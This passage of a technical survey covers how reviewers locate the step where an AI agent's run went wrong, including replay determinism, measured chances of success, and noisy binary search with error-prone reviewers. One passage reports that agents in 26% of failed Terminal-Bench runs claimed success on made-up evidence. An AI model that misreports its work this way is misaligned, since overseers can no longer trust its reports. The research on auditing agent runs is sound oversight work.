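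Alpern and Schneider explain why such a failure can't be traced to a single step. They define *liveness properties* as those requiring that some "good thing" eventually happens. By definition, no partial execution rules the good thing out. They also prove that every requirement on an execution combines a safety property with a liveness property. "Change the booking without charging the wrong card", for example, forbids a wrong charge and requires a change. A wrong charge happens at a particular step, but if the agent never changes the booking, it could still have done so after any step before the run ended.

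Benchmarks for finding the faulty step still need a label for each failure. For omissions, Naagarajan and Streif use the point where the agent gave up, meaning the transfer to a human or the last step in which it used a tool. This point is almost always at or near the end, so a rule that simply picks the last step is correct for 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's airline failures, 88% of the 8B model's airline failures and 96% of the 8B model's retail failures.

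The rule succeeds because of the labelling convention. Among the 38 failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, that step came on average 42% of the way through the run. On these failures, the best fixed rule (always first, always middle or always last) was right 44.2% of the time, and random guessing was right 42.5% of the time. Guessing does so well because many of these runs have only a few steps.

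If the reviewer were asked whether the goal was still reachable, a binary search would do just as well on omissions, and just as trivially. The reviewer would answer "yes" at every state before the last, so the search would end at the final step.

The convention can also make a competent reviewer score poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-24B, acting as the judge, found the labelled step in 41% of the 8B model's airline failures and 5% of the 70B model's. After the researchers told it that the decisive step in an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Most of its earlier answers had pointed to something early in the run, where a person looking for the root cause might also look.

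Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed-position rule. This comparison matters for the failure logs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Always naming the first step is right for 15.9% of the logs from automatically generated teams, and always naming the last step is right for 12.1% of the logs from hand-built teams. The best results in the original study were 25.4% and 8.6%, respectively, so the fixed-position rule did better on the hand-built teams. Later systems have reached 51.6% on the automatically generated teams, far more than position alone can explain.

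### What exact replay requires

A reviewer often has to restore an intermediate state before checking it, and the restored state can differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the environment state, such as files and databases, from the process state, which includes open files and the current position in the random number stream. A reviewer can usually ignore the process state when only inspecting a table, but not when letting the agent continue from the restored point.

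A run can continue differently from a restored snapshot even when that snapshot is identical to the saved one. One experiment tested this with 24 intermediate states in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which tool calls can fail at random. A fixed script replaced the agent, so no language model could add variation. The experiment restored each saved state in a new process with the same random seed and compared what followed with the original run. Hashes confirmed that the restored and saved snapshots were identical, but the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

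The runs differed because the restored run restarted the random number stream, while the original run had already used part of it by the time of the snapshot. Different calls therefore failed in each run. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the stream, all 24 continuations matched.

Restoring a snapshot several times and checking that the copies agree is not enough to test it, because the copies can all share the same error. In this experiment, five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases because all five started from the same wrong position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore call for a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run under a fixed script. The reference has to be the original run or a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions.

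Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and the final score never changed. Naagarajan and Streif's check on their additional environments also compared only final results. A replay of the full run had to reproduce the benchmark's own verdict, which it did for 116 of 120 retail runs and all 100 telecom runs in τ²-bench, and for 198 of 203 coding runs. They dropped τ²-bench's airline tasks, where only 80 of 100 matched. This check reasonably supports claims about whether a goal state is reachable, but it wouldn't establish that an agent continues from a restored state as it would have originally.

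Exact replay may be impossible when a run includes calls to a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and the text differed in all four comparisons, a very small sample. On a server they controlled, the text matched for all 34 calls. A reviewer who can't get exact replay has to settle for a statistical match, which takes many continuations to show that restored runs behave like unrestored ones on average.

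### Designing work so that its states are checkable

Developers can do much of this preparation before an agent starts. A checkpoint should save the agent's context along with its files. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point, restores both to the same step. If it restored only the files, the context would describe work that no longer exists.

Checkpoints are most useful where the work is coherent, for example after an agent has finished renaming a function throughout a program. They aren't needed after every step, because the reviewer can read the few steps between two neighbouring checkpoints.

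Tests can supply the standard at each checkpoint. For the retailer's joined table, a rule of one row per order would have done this. Where no test is possible, the agent can write down what it believes it has established. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, keep contradictions visible and make verification easy. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds the idea of a ledger that records when each claim held and retires a claim once a newer one contradicts it. With such links, a reviewer can check a belief against one passage in one source without reading the rest of the search.

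The agent that made the mistake also writes the interim claims, so a reviewer who reads only those claims is judging the agent's description of the state. The reviewer has to compare at least some of the claims with the files or sources. In debates between AI systems, the debaters supply the states, and an opponent has a reason to make that comparison.

Detecting omissions requires a different kind of claim. Turing noticed that assertions about states don't show that a program ever finishes, so he also asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. For a customer-service agent, this could be the number of requests still open. A developer can also add deadlines, such as requiring the agent to have opened the reservation by step 10. A missed deadline is a violation at a definite step, so a reviewer can search for it, but a strict deadline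 will also flag some runs that were only slow.

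## What does the search find when errors are gradual, repaired or repeated?

A binary search ends at a crossing even when errors don't persist, but the step it finds may not be the one the reviewer needs. Agents repair some of their errors, and in a single run they can also make several unrelated errors, make two that cancel out, or gradually lose their chance of success.

### Small examples of each case

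Suppose an agent adds up a company's unpaid invoices in eight steps, converts the total from euros to dollars and reports a wrong figure. The reviewer starts with state 4.

| What happens in the run | States 1 to 8 | Reviewer's answers | Step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 deletes some invoices, step 4 restores them, step 7 uses a wrong exchange rate | good, bad, bad, good, good, good, bad, bad | 4 good, 6 good, 7 bad | 7 |
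| The same, but step 5 restores the invoices | good, bad, bad, bad, good, good, bad, bad | 4 bad, 2 bad, 1 good | 2 |
| Step 3 counts an invoice twice, step 6 uses a wrong exchange rate | good, good, then bad throughout | 4 bad, 2 good, 3 bad | 3 |

The first two runs contain the same errors and differ only in when the agent restores the invoices. In the first, the agent has restored them by state 4, so the search moves to later steps and finds the wrong exchange rate. In the second, state 4 is still bad, so the search ends at step 2, a deletion that the agent later undid. When the reviewer corrects that step, the total is still wrong because the exchange rate hasn't been fixed.

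In the third run persistence holds, and the search finds the first error. But correcting that error doesn't fix the whole run, because the exchange rate is unrelated to the duplicate invoice. The reviewer has to correct step 3, redo the later steps and search again.

When errors cancel out, two careful reviewers can name different steps. Say step 3 counts a €500 invoice twice, step 4 drops a different €500 invoice, and step 7 uses a wrong exchange rate. A reviewer who checks the running total finds it right at states 4 and 6 and names step 7. A reviewer who checks the list of invoices finds it wrong from state 3 onwards and names step 3. Correcting only step 3 and repeating the other recorded steps would make the previously correct euro total €500 too low.

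A gradual failure may not be caused by any single step. Suppose a coding agent starts with an 80% chance of success, and after each of its eight steps the chance is 70, 60, 55, 45, 35, 25, 10 and 0%. No step lowers the chance by more than 15 percentage points. If the reviewer calls a state good when the chance is at least 50%, the search returns step 4. With a threshold of 30% it returns step 6, and with a threshold of 15% it returns step 7.

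### Repairs and second faults in real runs

Agents often repair their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, though one recovery took 78.

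A binary search usually misses such brief errors. In a run of 156 steps, it checks so few states that if two neighbouring states at a random place are bad, it has only about a one in ten chance of checking either of them. Missing these errors helps a reviewer who wants to know why the run failed, but not one who wants to find the first error.

Agents completed the task about as often when they recovered from only some of their errors (18.0% of runs) as when they recovered from none (20.6%). When they recovered from every error, they completed it in 60.0% of runs. These figures don't isolate the effect of recovery, because a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors and may involve a harder task.

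A repair can also look complete when it isn't. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, point out that two screenshots can be identical even though a hidden configuration file has changed. To test whether an agent has restored an earlier state, they replay the remaining actions of a run that succeeded and see whether it succeeds again. By this standard, agents rarely restored an earlier state on their own. A separate procedure that gave them the state to restore raised the success rate more than tenfold. These findings are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues, who count any route past an error as a recovery.

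Second faults are fairly common too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 26 runs, the model found a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. In another eight, the second fault was in the harness, the software that runs the agents.

Most of these runs come from the failure logs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, in which humans labeled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The language model instead looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The two steps matched in 40 of 88 runs. The model's step was earlier in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. It was later in 11, mostly because the human had marked a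 real error that the agents later repaired. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 by hand but have no human fault records to compare with the model's.

They also found that 26 of the 58 logs from hand-built teams ended in a crash after the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Correcting the labelled step might not have made such a run succeed.

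Attributing a failure to a single step requires a rule for choosing that step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where replacing the agent's action with the ideal action, then letting the agents continue, turns failure into success. A run with two independent errors may have no such step. *ReCast* (2026) also targets the earliest decisive error and notes that other steps may still contain errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead looks for every step that is wrong, stays uncorrected and contributes to the failure. In the third invoice run, those would be steps 3 and 6.

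### Measuring where a run loses its chance of success

Shen and colleagues measured how much each step changed the agent's chance of success, instead of relying on judgements about which step was wrong. They define the *prefix value* V(t) of state t as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from that state with its remaining steps. V(0) is therefore the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and V is 0 at the end of a failed run. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), which is negative when the agent partially recovers. Over a failed run, the losses add up to V(0).

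Their decisive step is the one with the largest loss. Their point of no return is the earliest point from which the 95% upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%.

In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from state 5 and in none of 32 from state 6. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had just settled on the wrong part of the program as the source of the bug.

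The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and had up to 100 steps per run. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. Shen and colleagues studied only failures on tasks that it had solved between two and six times, because on the others its chance was close to 0 or 1 from the start. That left 21 tasks, from which they measured 47 failed runs in four stages:

1. **Screening.** They ran eight continuations from the start, from every fifth state up to state 50 and from every tenth after that.
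2. **Bisection.** Where V differed by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring screened states, they tested the state halfway between them and moved into the half with the larger loss, until one step was left. They did this for up to three gaps per run.
3. **Confirmation.** They raised the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest loss.
4. **Point of no return.** Starting at the first screened state with no successes, they ran up to 24 continuations per state. No success in 24 gives an upper confidence limit of 10%, which passes, while a single success gives 19%, which doesn't. They then searched backwards for the earliest state that passed.

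Without the screening, halving could miss the largest single drop. Suppose V falls by 10 points at each of the first four steps and by 30 points at step 6 of eight. The first half loses 40 points and the second half 30, so a search that always picks the half with the larger loss ends at a step where V fell by only 10. The bisection stage has the same weakness, but only within gaps of five or ten steps.

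### Cliffs and gradual failures

Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and *erosion* otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A smaller agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, produced 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion.

The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, so a reviewer who inspected only the edits would usually have started too late.

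Estimates from eight continuations vary a good deal by chance, so the researchers fitted each run with a curve that can only fall. The raw estimates rose by at least 25 points somewhere in 33 runs, but in only two did the confidence intervals before and after the rise not overlap. In one of these, the agent succeeded in 2 of 8 continuations from state 60 and in all 8 from state 70. Eight continuations per state are too few to reveal smaller recoveries, so there may have been more than two.

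Shen and colleagues tested how precisely the schedule locates the decisive step by treating the fitted curves as the truth and simulating the schedule 20 times on each. The full schedule used about 276 continuations and found the exact step in 28% of simulations (39% for cliffs and 22% for erosion). It came within three steps in 47% of all simulations. Even with 32 continuations, an estimate of V has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and in erosion several steps can lower V by nearly the same amount. Leaving out the confirmation stage reduced the number of continuations to 147, but the schedule then found the exact step in only 16% of simulations.

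The schedule works much better when one step causes most of the loss. On artificial curves with a single loss of at least 40 points, it landed within one step of that loss 94% of the time. The poor result on real runs is therefore largely due to the size and number of the losses.

Finding the point of no return doesn't require comparing several similar losses. It came a median of 2 steps after the decisive step in cliffs and 13 steps after it in erosion. But the point identified isn't always final. In a run on Sphinx, a program for producing documentation, the researchers placed it at step 76, yet continuations succeeded 4 out of 8 times from state 94 and 8 out of 8 times from state 96. Their definition covers every later state, but the schedule tests only some of them. The original run stopped at the 100-step limit, so the agent had presumably found a working fix and failed to submit it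 in time.

### What people and models mark as the first mistake

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. A person with a software background did the same for 30 of those runs, without seeing the outcomes or the curves. The table shows where their answers fell relative to the decisive interval. This is the narrowest stretch to which the schedule had traced the largest loss, and it is usually a single step.

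| Position of the answer | Four judge models | One human |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive interval | 67 | 3 |
| Inside it | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |

V did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps that the models marked. Among the steps that the human marked, the researchers had measured V on both sides of 10, and it did not fall at 5 of those.

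These results show that a label for the first mistake is a poor guide to where the agent's chances of success dropped sharply, but they don't prove that the labels were wrong. The instructions asked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure, which need not be the step that reduced those chances the most. The schedule also often misses the exact decisive step, and with as few as 16 continuations on each side of a label, a small drop can easily measure as zero.

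The two GPT-6 judges also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and the human judge did in 1 of 10. Some of these may be errors that the agent later repaired.

False alarms matter if a controller uses the labels to decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated that expected success would rise from 44% to 57% if the controller restarted as soon as a fresh start looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting at a judge's label would lower expected success by 3 to 8 points. They then carried out 240 restarts at the measured points, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

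However, the calculation assumes that the measured method never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the point labelled by either GPT-6 judge succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 29% for restarting at the measured point. The measured method's advantage therefore applies to a controller watching live runs and matters little to a reviewer who already knows that the run failed.

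Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two agents from one model family, using the same surrounding software and part of one benchmark. All four judges came from one company, and there was only one human annotator, so they could not measure how much people agree. V also depends on how many steps remain. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% ran out of steps, and when the researchers gave ten runs a full step budget at every screened state, the decisive step moved later in four of them. For the smaller agent, 58% of continuations ran out, above the 35% limit the researchers had set.

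### When the failure becomes visible

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered many more failures but did not run continuations. The researchers annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three kinds of surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels.

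They marked three points in each run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, and it may not be the first error. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. The third point is the first visible sign of failure, if there was one.

The median step was about 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for lock-in and about 16 for the first visible sign. Within individual runs, the median gap between decisive error and lock-in, when a repair was still possible, was only one step, even though the two medians are five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of runs, while in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps.

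In one run, the agent tried to change into a Git repository at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent built a website in the wrong directory. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, but the first error message came at step 23. A reviewer who checked the state between those steps, rather than reading the log for error messages, could have found the files in the wrong directory.

The agent could presumably still have moved those files at step 22. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if they saw no recovery, without claiming that recovery was impossible. Their lock-in therefore depends on what the agent did later, so a reviewer can't determine it from an intermediate state alone.

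The researchers tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recognize, from the first part of a run and without the outcome, that the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. Of the openings the model labeled as locked in, 82% were. But it recognized only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its median warning time was zero steps, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened. A binary search with this model as the reviewer would often continue into the later half even though the run had already locked in.

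The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them. The share of these errors that were recognized rose from 3% to 22%, which suggests that a reviewer should have the full task description at every check.

Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. An early mistake, even the first in the log, is therefore weak evidence of what made a run fail.

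In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually from lock-in onwards. A reviewer of a late state should therefore rerun the tests instead of accepting the agent's report.

### Which step should the reviewer search for?

The first error is a good target when agents rarely revise their work, as in a short derivation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains reasoning-scoring models to treat a chain as wrong once any step is wrong. Under this rule, a chain stays wrong after its first error, but a reviewer needs the earlier steps to judge whether one has occurred, and the error may have been harmless. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore counts a later step as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake.

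Reviewers often want to find the decisive step, but binary search is a poor way to do it. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, the reviewer has to compare losses across the whole run, and no yes-or-no question about a single state can show whether the largest loss came before or after it. Defining the decisive step as one whose correction would have saved the run doesn't help much. If correcting step 40 would not have saved the run, step 20 or step 60 could still be decisive.

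Of the three targets, the point of no return suits binary search best. The reviewer judges whether the agent still has a realistic chance of success from a given state, and a low chance seldom recovers. Suppose 100 runs continue from a state with a 15% chance of success, so that about 15 succeed. At most about 30 can later reach a state with a chance of 50% or more, because at least half of those would succeed. So at most about 15 of the 85 or so failures pass through such a state. If the starting chance is 5%, at most about 5 of the 95 or so failures do. This reasoning assumes the same agent and the same remaining budget.

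A binary search for the point of no return in a 100-step run would need up to 168 continuations, at 24 for each state tested. Shen and colleagues' screening and point-of-no-return stages together used about 169 per run, so halving from the start would have saved almost no continuations. The step at the point of no return may be only the last of many small losses. A reviewer looking for the cause should therefore read backwards from it, usually further when the decline was gradual (erosion) than when it was sudden (a cliff). If the agent merely stopped too early, the search ends at or near the last step and reveals little about the cause.

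Without continuations, a reviewer can search for the origin of a particular defect found in the end state. In the first two invoice runs, the reviewer would check each selected state for a wrong exchange rate. States 1 to 6 pass and states 7 and 8 fail, so the search identifies step 7, regardless of whether the agent restored the deleted invoices at step 4 or step 5. In the third run, the reviewer can find both errors by searching once for the duplicate invoice and once for the wrong exchange rate. Each defect has to persist once it appears, and the reviewer has to recognize it in earlier states, where it may look different. An inflated total, for example, may first appear as a duplicate row.

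A gradual failure has no such defect, but the reviewer can still choose a minimum chance of success and restart from the last state that meets it. The exact step may matter little. When Bang and colleagues resumed a computer-use agent's failed runs one step before the error, the agent succeeded more often than when it started over, especially if it had only a few attempts. Resuming from a randomly chosen earlier state also worked better than starting over.

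## What happens when the reviewer answers wrongly?

A binary search never returns to a stretch it has discarded, so a single wrong answer loses the faulty step. A search through 1,024 steps succeeds only if all ten answers are right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the search succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). All figures in this section are for a run with one faulty step whose damage persists.

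Suppose the retailer's analyst misreads the total in state 12 as €400,000 and calls the state good. The search moves on to steps 13 to 16. The analyst correctly judges states 14 and 13 bad, so the search ends at step 13, which calculated each region's share. The four answers don't reveal the mistake, because a fault in step 13 would have produced the same answers.

The search ended right beside the misjudged state, as it will whenever the later answers are correct. After a wrong "good", every remaining state is bad, so correct answers move the search back towards the misjudged state. After a wrong "bad", every remaining state is good, so correct answers move the search forward towards it.

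### Asking each question several times

The simplest remedy is to repeat every state check and go with the majority. With three answers per state, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so all ten majorities are right about 75% of the time, using 30 queries. Five answers per state raise this to about 92%, using 50 queries. Ending each vote as soon as one answer has a majority reduces the average number of queries to about 22 and 33, respectively, with the same success rates.

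Mathematicians study this problem as the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player looks for an object by asking questions and the other sometimes answers wrongly. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces the game to two sources. In 1961, Alfréd Rényi supposed that a given percentage of answers are wrong because the person answering misunderstands the question or doesn't know certain facts. In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam asked how many questions it takes to find a number up to a million if the other player may lie once or twice.

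The counting argument for the lower bound extends to Ulam's version. If a reviewer makes at most one mistake in q queries, either all q answers are correct or exactly one is wrong. The answers must therefore distinguish 1,024 × (q + 1) possibilities, which takes at least 14 queries. But no reviewer can promise a maximum number of mistakes, so Rényi's version is closer to a real review.

### Keeping a probability for every step

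A better method, which Ben Or and Hassidim (2008) describe in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, treats each answer as evidence and discards nothing:

1. Give each of the 1,024 steps the same probability of being the faulty one.
2. Find the state that splits the probability most evenly, so that the faulty step is about as likely to come before it as after it. Ask the reviewer to judge that state.
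3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the answer is "bad", multiply the probability of every step up to that state by 0.9 and of every later step by 0.1. If it is "good", do the reverse. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until one step reaches a chosen probability, such as 95%.

When a query splits the probability exactly in half, the answer multiplies the probability on the side it supports by 1.8 and the probability on the other side by 0.2. Suppose step 700 is faulty and the reviewer gets the first answer wrong but the next three right.

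| Query | State checked | Answer | Probability that the fault is in steps 513 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 512 | bad (wrong) | 10% |
| 2 | 284 | good | 18% |
| 3 | 411 | good | 32% |
| 4 | 481 | good | 58% |

The fifth query goes to state 585, in the half that a plain search would have discarded. Late in the search, one step may hold most of the probability, so no state splits it evenly. The search then queries the states just before and just after that step.

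Google has tried this method on flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, tested it on 13,600 cases in which a test had started to fail. They also allowed for the possibility that the failure was a fluke and no change was to blame, which was true in about 40% of the cases. The equivalent in an agent's run would be that the end state was fine after all.

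Every version of the Bayesian search was more accurate than every version of ordinary bisection, even when bisection ran the test eight times at each point. Most of the advantage came from recognizing flukes. When there was a real culprit, the gain was small, with the full version of the Bayesian search right about 97.5% of the time and bisection without repeats right 96.1% of the time. The full version also gave higher starting probabilities to changes in files closely connected to the test. On average, it needed fewer test runs than any version of bisection with repeats. The cases came from a system that already used the Bayesian search, which may have favoured it.

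Henderson and colleagues assume that a "fail" verdict can be wrong but a "pass" verdict is always right. Human reviewers probably err the other way, because they may overlook a duplicated order but are usually right when they point to one. The update can allow for this with separate error rates for missed damage and false alarms.

Reviewers rarely know these rates. *Git Bayesect* (2026), a tool for searching version histories, starts with a rough estimate of how often each answer occurs on either side of the change and refines it as answers come in. It still assumes that answers on the same side are independent.

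### How many queries the better method needs

An answer that is always right can supply one bit of information. An answer that is wrong with probability p supplies at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For p = 10%, H(p) is 0.469, so each answer supplies at most 0.531 bits. Finding one step among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so it needs at least 10/0.531, or about 19, queries.

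The general formula is log₂ n/(1 − H(p)). It is only the leading term, the part that dominates when n is very large, so a reviewer who stops after 19 queries has no guarantee of having found the right step. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove a bound that also holds for short searches. If the faulty step is equally likely to be anywhere, a search that fails with probability at most δ needs an average of no more than

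(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3)/(1 − H(p))

queries. For 1,024 steps and a 10% error rate, this gives about 33 queries for 95% confidence and 37 for 99%. In the other direction, a lower bound from Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, shows that no method can reach 95% with fewer than about 16 on average. Both bounds concern averages, so a single search may take longer.

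| Error rate | All ten answers right | Leading term | Enough for 95% confidence, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 14 | 24 |
| 10% | 35% | 19 | 33 |
| 20% | 11% | 36 | 62 |
| 30% | 3% | 84 | 146 |

The average number of questions can also be misleading. Gretta and Price point out that a method with a permitted failure rate of δ can lower its average by sometimes giving a wrong answer without asking anything. They named this variant "SillyBayesianScreeningSearch". For methods that don't do this, they prove that in long searches, nearly every successful run needs almost as many questions as the full leading term.

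The theory took decades to settle. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved a similar bound in 1974, in a Russian paper that Ben Or and Hassidim probably didn't know. Dereniowski and colleagues later found a serious gap in Ben Or and Hassidim's 2008 proof. The proof picks out queries by their position and treats the answers as independent, but earlier answers determine where later queries go.

For 1,024 steps at 92% confidence, the proven bound is 31 queries, slightly fewer than the 33 or so that five-answer majority votes take when they end early. The gap widens in longer searches because there are more states to judge correctly, so each vote needs more answers. In Gretta and Price's experiments with very unreliable answers, repetition needed 2.3 times as many queries as their Bayesian method to search a billion positions.

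### When asking again doesn't help

All these figures assume that wrong answers are independent. This is reasonable for continuations, whose results vary by chance, but much less so for people. A reviewer who judges a state to be good because of a tidy summary will probably do so again tomorrow. In the extreme case, where a reviewer always repeats their first answer, asking three times per state triples the work and the success rate stays at 35%.

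The Bayesian method can do worse, because it counts each repeated answer as new evidence. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, one "good" gives odds of 9 to 1. The method raises this to 729 to 1 after three "good" answers, which is right if they are independent, but if they repeat the same judgement the odds should stay at 9 to 1. The search could therefore report 99% confidence that a correct step is the faulty one.

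Asking colleagues helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of fooling every reviewer, and on the other states each reviewer errs independently about 5% of the time. Each reviewer is still wrong about 10% of the time, but majorities of three now succeed in 55% of searches, compared with 75% if all errors were independent. Majorities of five succeed in 59%, compared with 92%. Adding more colleagues cannot raise the success rate above 60%, which is the chance that none of the ten states fools everyone.

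*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which repeating a question always gives the same answer, but errors on different questions are independent. A search can still find roughly the right place, because questions about neighbouring states provide new evidence, but it may be off by an amount that grows with log n.

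The search can't always find the exact faulty step if the reviewer's opinion of each state is fixed. State 40 is bad if the fault is in step 40 and good if the fault is in step 41. Every other state is the same in both cases, so only state 40 can separate the two steps. If the reviewer is wrong about state 40, no further state checks will correct the error.

Xu (2026), in *Local Search with Correlated Randomness*, considers a milder form of dependence, in which wrong answers may come in predictable runs but the sequence as a whole must keep a minimum amount of randomness. Xu analyses a method that rechecks both ends of the remaining stretch before narrowing it, and returns to the previous, wider stretch if either check fails. The method still reaches any chosen level of confidence if the errors are random enough. However, in the worst case he allows, his bound on the number of queries grows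 with the cube of the search depth, compared with linear growth for independent errors. Even these conditions exclude a reviewer with a permanent blind spot.

### Mistakes close to the faulty step

Reviewers are more likely to err near the faulty step, where good and bad states look most alike. For example, a wrong definition may affect only one line of a plan at first, but a whole table of figures thirty steps later.

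Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, allow the error rate to vary with position. In their model, each position has its own probability of producing a particular answer, and this probability never falls from one position to the next. The algorithm searches for the position where the probability crosses a target such as 50%. In a trajectory, a 50% target corresponds to the point where the reviewer becomes more likely than not to say "bad". If a fault enters at step 400 but most reviewers notice it only from step 430 onwards, the search ends near step 430, and further queries only increase confidence in that answer.

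Sometimes the reviewer's mistakes come mostly in the last few queries. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time in the first seven queries and 30% of the time in the last three. The full search succeeds only 30% of the time, but the first seven queries narrow the search to the right eight steps 87% of the time. Stopping there and reading the eight steps is then better than finishing the search.

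*Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) protects against mistakes near the dividing line by letting the two halves overlap. If the reviewer keeps 60% of the stretch after each answer, a wrong answer does no harm if the faulty step is only slightly on the wrong side of the checked state. Narrowing 1,024 steps to eight then takes ten queries instead of seven. In the example with a thirty-step delay, this would help early on, when the overlap is wider than thirty steps, but not later.

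### Different evidence and "I don't know"

A second opinion is more useful if it uses different evidence. If one analyst compares the total with the ledger, a second can look for duplicated order numbers without seeing the first analyst's answer. The first check would miss an error that leaves the total unchanged, but the second might catch it. If both analysts checked the total, they could easily make the same mistake.

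Reviewers should also be free to say "I don't know". A reviewer who can judge 80% of states with certainty and tosses a coin for the rest is wrong 10% of the time, so the bound for 95% confidence is 33 queries. If the same reviewer says "I don't know" and can judge a nearby state instead, ten certain answers take an average of about 12.5 queries. When two steps remain, there is no other state to try, so the reviewer has to read the steps.

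*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) notes that abstentions, like wrong answers, may become more frequent near the search target. Several "I don't know" answers in one stretch of the trajectory may therefore be a reason to read that stretch. Allowing abstentions does not help when a reviewer is confidently wrong.

### Checking the step at the end

Whatever method the reviewer uses, the search should finish with a step check. In the example with the misread total, the analyst would read step 13 and find that it calculated the shares correctly from the table it had. A correct step can't turn a good state into a bad one, so at least one of the analyst's answers about states 12 and 13 was wrong. The analyst would then add up state 12 again, get €460,000, and resume the search between states 8 and 12, which would lead to step 11.

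If errors are independent, a reviewer can make even the plain search reliable by repeating the whole search until the final step proves faulty. This takes about 29 state checks and three step checks on average, assuming that the step checks are always right. But if the reviewer makes the same mistakes each time, every search will end at the same non-faulty step. The reviewer should therefore recheck the states just before and after that step, using different evidence, before starting again.

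A failed final check can also cast doubt on earlier answers. *Bayesian bisection* (2024) describes this problem for flaky tests. If the last version judged good turns out to be bad, all the versions judged good before it become suspect again, and there is little to do except restart on the smaller range. A reviewer who has kept a probability for every step can instead lower the probability of the step found not to be at fault and continue from there.

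Even an imperfect step check is useful. Suppose that after the search, one step has a 95% probability of being the faulty one, and that step checks are right 90% of the time, independently of the earlier answers. If the check finds a fault, the probability rises to 99.4%. If it finds none, the probability falls to 68%, which is a reason to keep looking.

A step check is less likely to repeat the reviewer's earlier mistake because it examines the action itself, such as a line of code, rather than its result. But a reviewer who knows where the search ended may expect to find a fault there. A colleague who doesn't know which step the search ended on could instead judge it along with a few nearby steps.

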